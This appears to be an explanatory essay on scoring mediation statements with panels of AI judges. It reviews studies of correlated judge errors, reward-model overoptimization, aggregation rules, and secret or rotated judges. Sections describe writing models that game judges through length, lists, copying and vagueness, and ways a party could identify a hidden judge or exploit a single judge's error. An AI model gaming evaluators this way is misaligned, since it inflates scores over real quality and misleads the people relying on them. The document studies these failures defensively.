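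Trusted human verdicts are the more general remedy. Xu and colleagues use them to decide whether a correction improves a judge on a given task. With ten or more trusted items, their test made no wrongful approvals in 6,000 decisions, although they can only show that the true rate of wrongful approval is below about 6%. Hossain and colleagues suggest using about 100 trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. For this dispute, those examples would again have to be versions of a single statement. Some claims can also be checked directly, such as whether a quoted email exists or whether the invoice adds up.

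Human ratings also contain errors, which can be mistaken for error the judges share, as with the résumé ratings. With two independent raters, an evaluator can correct for this by calculating the judges' errors separately against each rater's scores, then taking the covariance of the two sets of errors instead of the variance of either. If the raters' own errors are unrelated, they drop out of the covariance. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true error variance was 0.625. Scores from one noisy rater gave an estimate of 1.63, and scores from two gave 0.62.

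That method fails if the raters are fooled by the same things as the judges. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) gives a way to estimate how far a reference shares the judges' bias, using at least two judges and two references. The estimator assumes a simple model of the errors, and both real panels that Sunkavalli tried failed a preliminary check of that model. Even when the model fits, the estimator treats any bias that affects judges and references equally as quality. For example, if experienced mediators also find a statement more convincing when it cites a standard by number, comparing the judges with their ratings won't reveal that bias.

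### Mean, median, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

The mediator also has to choose how to combine the scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) defines three common rules: take the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the scores' variance. The median is a fourth option.

The next table applies all four to invented drafts, with half the variance as the penalty. The top row is the honest draft, which the others must beat.

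| Draft | Merit | Judges' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 6.5 | 6.5 from all five | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| One judge fooled | 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 10 | 6.8 | 6 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Three judges fooled | 6 | 6, 6, 9, 9, 9 | 7.8 | 9 | 6 | 6.7 |
| One judge unfairly harsh | 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 | 7.2 | 8 | 4 | 5.9 |
| All five fooled | 6 | 8 from all five | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

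The mean lets through a draft that fools one judge badly enough. The median ignores a single fooled judge but gives full credit to a draft that fools three. The minimum blocks both drafts, since one judge that isn't fooled is enough. It also rejects the best draft in the table because one judge scores it unfairly low. The penalty has the same drawback, and it marks the draft down further because of that judge.

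None of the four rules blocks a draft that every judge overrates. If every judge scores it two points too high, the mean, median and minimum all rise by two. The variance doesn't change, so the penalized mean also rises by two. The choice of rule only affects how much errors specific to individual judges change the combined score.

The best rule for private errors depends on how they are distributed. If they are normally distributed, the mean uses the scores most efficiently. In the worked example, when a contractor selects drafts using a known panel of five judges, the overstatement is 0.84 with the mean, about 0.89 with the median and about 0.97 with the minimum. If a judge sometimes fails completely, the median is safer. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) proves that a single biased judge can shift a mean by any amount, whereas median-type rules hold until half the panel fails.

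On a 0-to-10 scale, one judge in five can shift the mean by at most two points, which would matter in this dispute. This can happen without bad intent. The software in Acharya and colleagues' experiments recorded a score of zero whenever a judge's reply didn't follow the required format, which happened with the smallest judge on up to 33% of one set of prompts. A mediator should catch these cases and ask the judge again, however the scores are combined.

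*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, uses the median of three judges for a similar reason. Its judges assess whether a text meets specific requirements. If two output yes and one outputs no, the median is yes, while the mean would be two-thirds, a verdict no judge gave.

The minimum and the median also require every judge to use the same scale. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that these rules are meaningless if each reward model adds its own constant. Suppose one of five judges scores everything three points below the others. The minimum is then almost always that judge's score, and the other four rarely affect the result. The mean doesn't have this problem when it is used to rank drafts for the same case. The mediator could align the judges by having them all score the same set of old statements and adjusting their scales to match.

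When the judges are on a common scale, the rule for combining their scores may not matter much. Afrin and Shihab had a panel of five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The minimum and the penalized mean each chose a correct answer for 13 problems, and the plain mean did so for 12.

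## What panels of judges have achieved in experiments

In most experiments on panels, the panel itself chooses the winning text. These experiments correspond to a contractor who can run the mediator's panel or has put together a panel of its own. If the contractor selects with one outside judge, adding similar judges to the mediator's panel shouldn't change the expected gain, and the 25-judge experiment shows why. Its 76% transfer ratio for summaries is an average over many scoring judges with different pretraining, so a panel that scored each summary by the mean of those judges' scores would have shown the same average gain.

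### Two results from 2023

In 2023, two groups tested whether a panel prevents overoptimization, the pattern in which a judge's score keeps rising while quality falls. Coste and colleagues found that it largely does. They repeated the experiment in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human raters, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters to label training data for five much smaller reward models. All five started from the same pretrained model and saw the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. In some runs, the researchers also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters disagree about that often.

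They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With judges of 44 million parameters, selecting with a panel gave a final gold score up to about 30% higher than selecting with a single judge, or about 75% higher with the flipped labels. The gold score never began to fall when the panel used the minimum or the variance penalty. The plain mean prevented a fall with clean labels but not with flipped ones.

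A harder test was to train a writing model on the panel's scores. Using the lowest score or penalizing variance among the scores reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single judge, eliminating overoptimization required a drift penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues came to a less hopeful conclusion later that year. They built panels of five from the reward models in their 25-judge experiment, which had learned from human preferences. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen text above an ordinary, unselected one. These are the win rates with the largest judges and the plain mean:

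| What chose the text | Summaries, best of 64 | Replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 81.6% |

Under the normal model, the summary win rates correspond to correlations of about 0.59, 0.63 and 0.70 with the larger model. The gain from the most varied panel was therefore nearly a fifth larger than the gain from a single judge. Five medium-sized models with different pretraining won 85.0% of the time, about as often as one model with four times as many parameters as each of them.

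The larger model might have shared the panels' errors, so Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the comparison using PaLM 2 instead, a general-purpose Google model that had not seen the preference data. Single judges were still clearly worse than panels. Panels whose judges had different pretraining still did better on summaries, but on replies the two kinds of panel were too close to tell apart.

Both groups found that panels beat single judges at best-of-n and that training could still exploit a panel. They disagreed about how much error survives, mainly because they measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues trained small judges on the gold model's labels, then used the same gold model to grade the results. If the gold model overrated long answers, a small judge that also overrated them would have counted as correct. The design could detect only errors that came from the judges' small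 size, limited data, random seeds and flipped labels. Random flips don't consistently favor any style of writing, so they probably did little to make the five judges err together.

Human preferences can contain a consistent taste that all the judges trained on them can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined what their trained models wrote and found faults that the scores did not reflect. They trained each model roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked scores during a run, when the model might still have been able to exploit the judge further.

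The result with human preferences is probably the better guide for a mediator. The synthetic experiment shows that a panel can remove errors due to chance in training, but a mediator also has to worry about tastes that a judge learned from people.

### Faults that every judge rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues trained writing models on the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining. The writing models showed the following faults whether they were trained on the whole panel or on each member alone, although not every member encouraged lists so strongly. The last column is an extrapolation to the contractor's dispute.

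| Fault | Change in the experiment | What a mediator might see |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | About half of the replies contained lists, compared with 8% in the preference data | Numbered points where the argument depends on a sequence of events |
| Length | Summaries became twice as long | A statement that fills all 800 words when 400 would do |
| Copying | Overlap with the original post doubled | Long extracts from emails with little explanation |
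| Vagueness | News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers | "The client's changes caused delay," with no dates or number of days |

Some of these features could have merit in a dispute. An extract from a signed change order is good evidence, and a numbered chronology can be easier to follow than continuous prose. But the panel's score could go up in the same way whether or not the extract or the numbering helped, which makes the score difficult for the mediator to interpret.

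Vagueness is the most worrying of the four for this mediator. The reward models that encouraged it had been trained to judge whether one text supports another, and the mediator's AI similarly scores how well the documents support each statement. The documents are less likely to contradict a vague statement such as "The client's changes contributed to the delay" than a specific one such as "the two change orders added 12 days." All the judges on a panel could therefore prefer the vague statement, even though the specific one is far more useful for proposing a settlement.

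Panels also helped least on this task, improving only slightly on single judges, and varying the judges' pretraining made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every model could easily get a high score in the same way, by writing something short. A mediator could reduce the problem by scoring both how specific a statement is and how well the documents support it.

All these faults appeared in training, which changes a writing model much more than best-of-16 does. But selection could still make an uncommon feature common. If 8% of the contractor's drafts were lists, a batch of 16 would contain at least one list 74% of the time. A panel that strongly preferred lists would then choose one in most disputes. Length would change less, because the contractor can only choose among lengths the writing model already produces, and none can exceed 800 words.

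### An audit of 31 panels

Afrin and Shihab measured overstatement directly, using problems with known answers. They formed all 31 possible panels of one to five judges from a pool of five. Every panel chose from the same answers to 120 school mathematics problems, with up to 32 answers per problem.

With 32 answers, the panel of five chose a correct answer on about three more problems in a hundred than the single judges did on average (a difference of 0.028, 95% interval 0.003 to 0.058). The panel's overstatement was lower by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139), on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The panel clearly reduced the overstatement in the winning answer's score, but the evidence that it chose better answers is much weaker.

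The worked example has the same pattern. A known panel of five cuts the overstatement by a third but raises merit by only 12%.

No way of combining the judges' scores reliably beat the plain mean on quality, including one that gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped and one that tried to separate quality from the judges' common biases. Afrin and Shihab also picked the single judge that had done best on a separate set of problems. On the test problems, that judge found 9 correct answers, compared with 12 for the panel's mean, and it overstated its winners by 0.104 more than the panel's mean did.

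These are small numbers from a narrow test. The writing model had only 360 million parameters and solved about 3% of the problems per attempt. Only 44 of the 120 problems had a correct answer among the 32, so no judge could do better than another on the other 76. Unlike the answers to these problems, a mediation statement isn't simply right or wrong. The fall in overstatement supports the theory, but its size may well differ with current models and legal prose.

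### Nine, 32 and 21 judges

Several studies have given panels of more capable models a fixed set of questions, with no selection among drafts. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on four sets of 1,000 items. In three sets the standard was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

| Task | Panel's majority vote | Best single member |
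|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two explanations fits a story | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two chatbot answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On the first set, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%, 22 points more than the panel. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would have been expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. People's errors also overlapped, but less. Kohli estimates that ten human raters were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

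Some obvious remedies did not help. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the strongest judges tended to fail on the same items. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different companies. Weighting the judges by their accuracy closed little of the gap to independent voting, even when the correct answers were used to set the weights.

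Li, Yu and Li (2026) got almost the same result with a much larger panel. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, they tested 32 models on the same three kinds of question that Kohli used with human labels. By Kohli's measure, the panels were equivalent to only 1.97 to 2.23 independent judges.

Choosing the members carefully helped more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two, ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. However, the search for these panels used the correct answers, so a mediator would need a set of trusted examples to copy it.

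*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for a panel. Its judges checked whether a product description supported a stated fact about the product, such as its color, which is a little closer to checking a mediation statement against its documents. Seven models from different developers, each given three differently worded prompts, made up the 21 judges.

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Together the 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent ones, not many more than Kohli's nine judges were worth. But the panel was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

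Adding model families helped more than adding prompts. Three models with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Nine judges from three families reached 93.7%. On this evidence, a mediator limited to three judges would do better to use models from three developers than to run one model with three different prompts.

The reference labels favored the panel, though. The researchers accepted 88.9% of them without human review because the panel's majority agreed with the generating software's label. On those items, the panel automatically counted as right and any judge that dissented counted as wrong. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12, and the researchers estimated from this that about 2.1% of the whole dataset had undetected errors of this kind. If the best single judge had been right on half of those mislabeled items and had agreed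 with the panel on the rest, the panel's real lead would be about one point instead of three.

In 37% of the panel's remaining errors that the researchers could identify, the majority accepted a fact that the description didn't support, often because the description mentioned something similar. In the dispute, a panel could likewise accept the contractor's claim that the floor is within tolerance because an email mentions checking the floor, even if the email gives no measurement.

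### When nobody knows which judge is best

Comparing a panel with its best member requires knowing which member is best. Kohli used the correct answers to find out, but a mediator doesn't have them. On the first set of sentences, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average. The panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average, though it hardly beat the best one.

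*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is an early argument for panels. It compares a panel of smaller models from different families with a single large judge such as GPT-4, the usual choice at the time. Across six datasets, the panel did better and cost less than a seventh as much. It also showed less bias toward text written by a judge's own model.

That last result matters if the contractor guesses which model the mediator uses and writes its drafts with the same one. If that model scores its own writing half a point too high, the contractor gains half a point when it is the only judge, but a tenth of a point when it is one of five and the others have no such bias.

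The best judge can also change with the task. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest at judging whether it was complete. A mediator who chose a judge for its skill at checking facts could get one that is poor at judging whether a statement covers all the issues.

However, the same study shows that a plain average can work poorly when some judges are much better than others. On one task, the average of all the judges scored 0.58, while the best single judge scored 0.63. A panel with weights fitted to the data scored 0.65, and a panel chosen separately for each text scored higher still. Weights helped more here than in the studies by Kohli and by Afrin and Shihab. Weights may be worth using when the judges differ widely and the mediator has enough human-rated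 examples to estimate them.

A panel that averages scores and is equivalent to 2.2 independent judges has 1/2.2, or about 45%, of its members' average error variance. A single member does better than the panel only if its own error variance is below that level. Finding such a judge requires trusted ratings of several versions of the same statement. Without them, the panel is the safer choice, because the mediator might otherwise pick one of the worse judges.

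### Text chosen because it scores well

Kohli's items were ordinary test questions that nobody had selected for high scores from the judges. The same is true of Li and colleagues' items and the product descriptions in *SynthAVE*. The correlations in these studies describe how often judges fail together on material not selected for high scores. The contractor's draft is different because it was selected for its high score.

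In the worked example, half of each judge's error variance is shared before selection. If the contractor selects on the mediator's panel of five, the winning draft's average overstatement is 0.84, of which 0.70 is shared error and 0.14 is private. Adding judges therefore can't remove most of the remaining error. An effective number measured on ordinary drafts doesn't show this change.

Measuring the correlation again on optimized text may not settle the matter. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less about how to rank a writing model's outputs as training went on, especially when the reward models had different pretraining. This disagreement does not necessarily make a panel more useful. Once nearly all the outputs are long, the extra points for length go to all of them and barely affect their ranking, so the judges can disagree more about the ranking while still overrating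 every text for the same reason.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested newer judges under optimization, but the task was answering factual questions. They trained two small models to answer or to say "I don't know," using judges' verdicts as the reward. The judges tended to doubt correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. After training against one of four strict judges, the models answered "I don't know" for 53% to 98% of the former-state capitals they could name before.

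With a majority vote of five judges at the same strictness, the two models still refused 85% and 95% of the questions about those capitals. Although the judges came from different developers, when one of the four judges wrongly rejected an answer, at least two of the other three usually rejected it too. Only 12 of the correct answers to the 750 training questions were about former states, and the panel rejected 10 or 11 of them. That was enough to make the models refuse nearly all questions of that kind.

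A firm that trained a writing model on a panel's scores could have a similar problem. If all the judges undervalued agreements made by telephone, the model could learn to leave them out of every statement, even in cases that depended on them. Selecting from 16 drafts wouldn't change the writing model, but it could still favor drafts that omitted the call.

The size of the effect depended heavily on how strict the judges were. At the strict setting, they accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. When Yue and Vance let each judge accept as many answers as the answer key did, one of the two models refused about 40% of the capitals after training with either of two judges, but only 3% and 7% with the other two. At that setting, a mediator would have had good reason to care which judge was used, but at the strict setting all four judges seriously damaged that model.

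## Hiding the judge or drawing it at random

A mediator who cannot remove a judge's errors can still make them harder to exploit. One way is secrecy, where the parties don't know which judge will score their statements. Another is rotation, where the mediator publishes a pool of judges and draws one at random for each case. Both can keep the contractor from choosing among its 16 drafts by the exact score that will count in the dispute, but neither makes any judge more accurate.

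### What secrecy takes away

In the worked example, hiding the mediator's only judge cuts the contractor's overstatement from 1.25 units to 0.62 and leaves the gain in merit unchanged. The remaining overstatement comes from errors the hidden judge shares with whichever judge the contractor uses instead; the hidden judge's private error no longer contributes.

The more the judges' errors correlate, the less overstatement secrecy removes. When errors are unrelated to merit, overstatement is proportional to the covariance between the errors of the judge used for selection and those of the mediator's judge. If the contractor runs the mediator's own judge, that covariance is the error variance σ². If it runs an equally good judge whose errors have correlation ρ with those of the mediator's judge, the covariance is ρσ². The rest of the calculation is unchanged, so secrecy removes a share of 1 −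 ρ of the overstatement. This share is half in the worked example and would be about a third at 0.65, the correlation that Kim and colleagues found for résumé ratings.

Real judges share some errors and differ in others. All five judges that Yang and colleagues tested favored length and italics, but special characters helped with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model and hurt with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. A contractor would therefore probably gain by padding its statement even if it didn't know which of these judges was used, but it would need to know the judge to tell whether adding special characters would help.

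Hiding the judge can give more protection against a party that has revised its draft many times to suit one judge, because most of the draft's gain in score may then come from errors that the mediator's judge doesn't make.

### How a secret judge becomes known

A mediator who wants a strong judge has only a few model families to choose from, so the contractor can guess which models are likely. Suppose the contractor has narrowed the choice to three equally likely models. It does better by running all three and selecting on their average score than by picking one. Its expected gain is then 2.28 units, of which 1.37 is merit and 0.91 is overstatement. Secrecy therefore removes only about a quarter of the original 1.25 units of overstatement.

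Hiding the model's name achieves even less if the party can obtain scores. Yang and colleagues compared a program that learned which edits a judge liked with one that tried edits at random. Both saw the judge's score after each of 25 edits and kept the best versions. On factual questions from one chatbot benchmark, the learning program raised scores by 2.85 points on a 9-point scale and the random one by 2.73. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from seeing the scores rather than from knowing the judge's habits. A service that lets parties test drafts on its own system, as the American Arbitration Association's simulator may in effect do, loses much of the protection that secrecy could offer.

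Past decisions are another source of information about a hidden judge. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring system with a secret formula. To reconstruct the formula, campaigners asked the public to donate their data.

Identifying a known model should be easier than reconstructing an unknown formula. Suppose the contractor has ten old statements with their scores, and runs a candidate model on each. If the candidate is the mediator's judge, the new scores should differ from the old ones only by run-to-run noise. Suppose the variance of that difference is 0.2, compared with 1 for two different judges, as in the worked example. After adjusting for differences in overall leniency, ten comparisons would typically favor the right model over a wrong one by roughly 40 to 1. The contractor would also need a good guess at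 the scoring instructions, because the wrong ones would make even the right model look like a different judge.

Mediation often leaves less evidence than this. In the contractor's dispute, the parties see only a proposed settlement, which depends on more than the scores. But a firm with hundreds of similar claims sees hundreds of proposals, compared with the client's one.

### When secrecy harms the people being judged

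That difference in knowledge matters in Ghalme and colleagues' model, where a bank decides which loan applicants to approve and applicants can alter their applications at a cost. Approval is worth 2 units more to them than refusal, so they will spend up to 2 units to get it. Earlier work assumed that applicants knew the bank's rule, but in this model they have to estimate it from other people's results.

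Suppose one number measures creditworthiness, applicants at 0 or above are good risks, raising the number by 1 costs 1 unit, and no applicant can spend more than 2 units. If the bank publishes a bar of 2, every good applicant can reach it and no bad one can. The bank then makes no mistakes, even though many applicants have altered their numbers.

If the bank hides the bar, a small error in applicants' estimate of it can lead the bank to refuse many good applicants. Suppose they estimate it at 1.9. The good applicants who start below 2 then stop short of the real bar, and the bank refuses them all. They make up 48% of all applicants if creditworthiness follows a standard bell curve. An estimate of 2.1 does much less damage, because only those between 0 and 0.1 wrongly conclude that the bar is out of reach.

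Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the bank's error rate when the rule is secret minus its error rate when the rule is public. They prove that this price is positive whenever

share of applicants whose outcome changes > 2 × error rate with a public rule

The proof is that a changed outcome either corrects a mistake the bank would have made with a public rule or creates a new one. The corrections can't outnumber the original mistakes, so if there are more than twice as many changes as original mistakes, the new mistakes must outnumber the corrections. The paper also proves that in every change, the bank refuses somebody it would have approved under a public rule.

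They tested this on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, using the site's own risk grades to define who deserved a loan. Keeping the rule secret lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had few examples to learn from, and by about 4 points even when each had 4,096. With few examples, the secret rule rejected roughly half of the good applicants it would have approved if they had known the rule. They also used the site's real social network to simulate what each person could observe. In this simulation, one woman's original application would have passed, but she altered it because nearly everyone she could observe had failed, and the altered version failed.

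Secrecy doesn't always hurt the bank. With one mixture of two overlapping bell curves, it lowered the bank's error rate however much the applicants learned. The bank in the model is also somewhat naive, because it hides its rule but prepares for applicants who know it. If the bank can predict what applicants will believe, it can again learn a rule nearly as good as the best available.

The large losses in this model come from the bar. If the mediator's settlement figure moves smoothly with the score, a party that slightly misjudges the mediator's taste loses only a little. But mediation can have a bar too. Suppose the mediator used to treat claims scoring below 6 as unsupported, and now requires a 7 because most parties select their drafts. A client who has never heard of draft selection could file a good statement and still score below 7.

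### Rotation gives a party the same target as a panel

Suppose the pool has *m* judges, and S₁ to Sₘ are the scores they would give a particular draft. If the mediator draws each judge with probability 1/*m*, then

expected score = S₁/*m* + S₂/*m* + … + Sₘ/*m* = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₘ)/*m*

The right-hand side is the score the draft would get from a panel that averages the same judges. This holds for every draft, so the expected score under rotation ranks the 16 drafts in the same order as the panel's score. A contractor that knows the pool and wants the highest expected score will send the same draft under rotation as to the panel, with the same expected merit and overstatement. For three judges, these are the figures already given for a secret judge that the contractor has narrowed to three equally likely models, because the contractor faces the same problem in both cases.

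The mediator should announce the result of the draw only after the statements are final. If the contractor learns it earlier, it faces a single known judge and can select for that judge's private errors. The mediator should also use the same judge for both sides. Otherwise a difference in general leniency between two judges would count as a difference between the statements.

A mediator who rotates judges runs only one model per statement, but the score then contains that judge's whole private error, which a panel would partly average out. For a firm with many cases, these errors will cancel over time, but the client has only one case, so no other scores offset the error from a bad draw.

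### Where a draw and an average differ

The equivalence applies to expected scores, but a party that needs to reach a particular mark may care instead about its chance of reaching it. Suppose the contractor has two drafts, the pool has three judges, and a statement needs a score of at least 7 to pass.

| Draft | Scores from the three judges | Mean | Chance of passing with a panel | Chance of passing under rotation |
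|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 9, 4, 4 | 5.7 | 0 | 1 in 3 |
| Even | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |

With a panel, neither draft passes, and the uneven one has the lower mean score. Under rotation, the uneven draft passes a third of the time and the even one never does, so a contractor who has to pass has a better chance with the uneven draft, even though two of the three judges think it poor. Rotation therefore restores the incentive to exploit an error that only one judge makes.

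The advantage reverses if the mark is 5.5. Both drafts pass the panel, but under rotation the even draft always passes and the uneven one still passes only a third of the time. Under rotation, a party therefore gains from an uneven draft only if it can't reach the mark with an even one.

A party gains even more by gambling on the draw if it can withdraw and file again. If each filing gets a newly drawn judge, the uneven draft has about a 70% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A mediator who rotates judges should therefore keep the first one for the whole dispute, including any refiling.

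### When uncertainty makes a party hedge

A party may also dislike risk for its own sake. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyze an employer who leaves a worker uncertain about how pay will depend on performance. The worker has two tasks, one of which takes λ times as much effort per unit as the other, and only the worker knows which. The employer announces two pay rules, each paying β per unit of measured performance on one task and *k*β on the other, with *k* below 1. A fair coin decides which rule applies, and the worker chooses how to spend effort without knowing the result.

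A worker who doesn't mind risk cares only about the average of the two rules. That average pays the same for both tasks, so all the effort goes into the cheaper one. This is the equivalence between a draw and an average again, and here it defeats the employer's purpose. A risk-averse worker has a reason to do some of both, because neglecting the task that turns out to pay more would mean a bad month. If *r* measures risk aversion, the difference between the two efforts is

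ln((λ − *k*) / (1 − *k*λ)) / (*r*β(1 − *k*))

as long as the worker does some of each. Take λ = 1.2, *k* = 0 and β = 1. At *r* = 1, the worker puts 0.31 units of effort into the cheaper task and 0.12 into the other. At *r* = 4 the figures are 0.23 and 0.19. Below about *r* = 0.4, the worker ignores the more expensive task altogether.

This balance costs the employer money, because a risk-averse worker wants higher pay to accept an uncertain rule. Ederer and colleagues prove that some openly announced rule beats the coin if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer's wish for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference between the tasks.

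When the employer does value balance highly, the coin does better in several extreme cases. For example, the worker may have only a slight hidden preference, or may be very risk-averse while the employer can measure performance precisely. The employer then does almost as well as if it knew the worker's preference. The comparison covers only pay rules that are linear in performance, and a more complicated public rule could do better than the coin.

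For the contractor, the two tasks might be tying each claim to a document and polishing the prose. One judge in the pool might mostly reward the documents and another the prose, since Cao and colleagues found that judges weigh the same attributes differently. A small contractor who badly needs the $40,000 might well hedge by choosing a draft that is decent on both. A firm with hundreds of claims can ignore the risk in any one of them and choose drafts for their average score across judges, so rotation would restrain a party that rarely files claims more than an experienced one. Hedging would not help against an error that every judge in the pool makes.

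Ederer and colleagues also consider an employer who picks the rule after seeing the results. This gives the worker an even stronger reason to balance the tasks, because the employer will tend to pay less for whichever task the worker favored. A mediator could read both statements and then pick the judge, but the losing side would reasonably suspect that the mediator had chosen a judge who would favor the other side.

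### The dispute over randomized classifiers

Researchers in computer security have debated random draws for years. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2016 paper that covers spam and malware filters, gives the basic argument that randomness hides information about the classifier from the attacker. Later work mostly concerns image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing an image too slightly for people to notice.

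Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat this as a game. They prove that if the attacker is penalized for making changes, no fixed classifier is the best defense against every attack, and that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. Suppose each of two classifiers can be fooled, but no single change to the image fools both. An attacker who knows which one is in use always succeeds, but succeeds only half the time when the classifier is chosen by a fair draw. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extends the theory to attackers who also choose at random.

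In an experiment on a standard set of small photographs, a random mixture classified 55% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for the usual defense of training one classifier on attacked images.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that this test used a poor attack, which tried to increase the average loss across the classifiers in the mixture. For linear classifiers, they prove that this amounts to attacking a blend of the classifiers, which may not itself be in the pool. The resulting change can fool none of the actual classifiers, even when a change aimed at one of them would have succeeded whenever that one was drawn. In the pass-mark example, the attack kept producing drafts that scored 6 with all three judges instead of a draft that scored 9 with one.

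Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack goes through the mixture's members one by one and keeps a change to the image if it doesn't make the mixture more accurate on average. With one common network design, a single classifier trained in the usual way got 45.7% of attacked images right. A pair with one member drawn at random appeared to get 61.1% under the old attack, but got only 40.7% under the new one. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the odds of drawing each member of the pair, the best policy was to always use the first.

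Another of their tests used three classifiers that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each was right about 87% of the time on images altered to fool one of the others, so attacks transferred badly. A random draw among the three still got only 14.9% right under the new attack, because the attacker could build a single change to an image that fooled several of them. A mediator who has checked that drafts selected using one judge do poorly with another therefore can't assume that rotating the two is safe. A contractor who knows which judges are in the pool can revise a draft to please one and then revise it again to please the next.

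These attackers could inspect the classifiers' internals and adjust every pixel, which is far more power than a contractor has over 16 finished drafts, so the size of the collapse probably doesn't carry over to mediation. But in mediation too, a defense can look strong only because the attack used to test it was a bad fit. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Dbouk and Shanbhag work out conditions in which randomization can still help and propose a better way to train the ensemble's members.

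### Random wordings of the judge's instructions

Yang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of rotation, in which they wrote three paraphrases of a language-model judge's prompt and picked one at random each time the judge scored an edited answer. Their editing program raised scores by an average of 3.11 points with a fixed prompt and 1.77 points with the random prompts, a reduction of about 43%.

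That reduction is useful and costs almost nothing, but it doesn't measure transfer. The program sent its edits to the randomized judge itself and saw the scores, whereas a contractor facing a secret judge sees none. The gain may have been smaller for at least two reasons. Some edits may have exploited one wording of the prompt and failed with the others. Or the changing prompts may have made the scores too noisy for the program to tell in 25 attempts which edits had helped.

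The difference matters to a mediator because a party could overcome noise by scoring each draft several times and averaging, so the defense would only make an attack take more scoring. If the edits really depended on the wording, even a party that did this would gain less. Either way, the three prompts all went to the same model, so varying them can't do much about preferences the model has under any wording. In *SynthAVE*, too, adding model families to a panel helped more than adding prompts.

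### Whether it is fair to keep parties guessing

Rotation conflicts with the principle that like cases should be treated alike. With a pool of three, two contractors who file identical statements in identical disputes have a two-in-three chance of facing different judges. If both file the uneven draft, there is a four-in-nine chance that one gets a 9 and the other a 4. Many courts also assign human judges at random, but they can't have every judge hear every case, whereas a mediator can run every model in the pool on every statement.

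*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) cites consistency in critical decisions as a reason to replace a randomized classifier with a fixed one. The method draws several random settings in advance, uses them all for every input, and takes a majority vote. With enough settings, the fixed vote's losses under attack stay close to those of the randomized classifier. The equivalent in mediation is a permanent panel of judges. It gives identical statements the same score, apart from run-to-run noise, and the party aims at the same expected score as under rotation. Rotation's main remaining advantage is lower cost, but scoring an 800-word statement with three or five models is cheap.

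The objection to secrecy is that people should know how they will be judged, so that they can prepare and can challenge mistakes. A defender can reply that the criteria may be public even if the model is not, just as an examination has a published syllabus but secret questions. Ederer and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who in 1830 wanted civil service candidates not to know which topics would come up, so that they would study all of them. They also cite legal scholars who think courts often prefer somewhat vague standards to precise rules because vague standards are harder to game.

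I think the reply is right about private error. If the mediator announces that scores will depend on how well the documents support each claim, an honest party loses nothing by not knowing that one model also gives higher scores to drafts with numbered headings.

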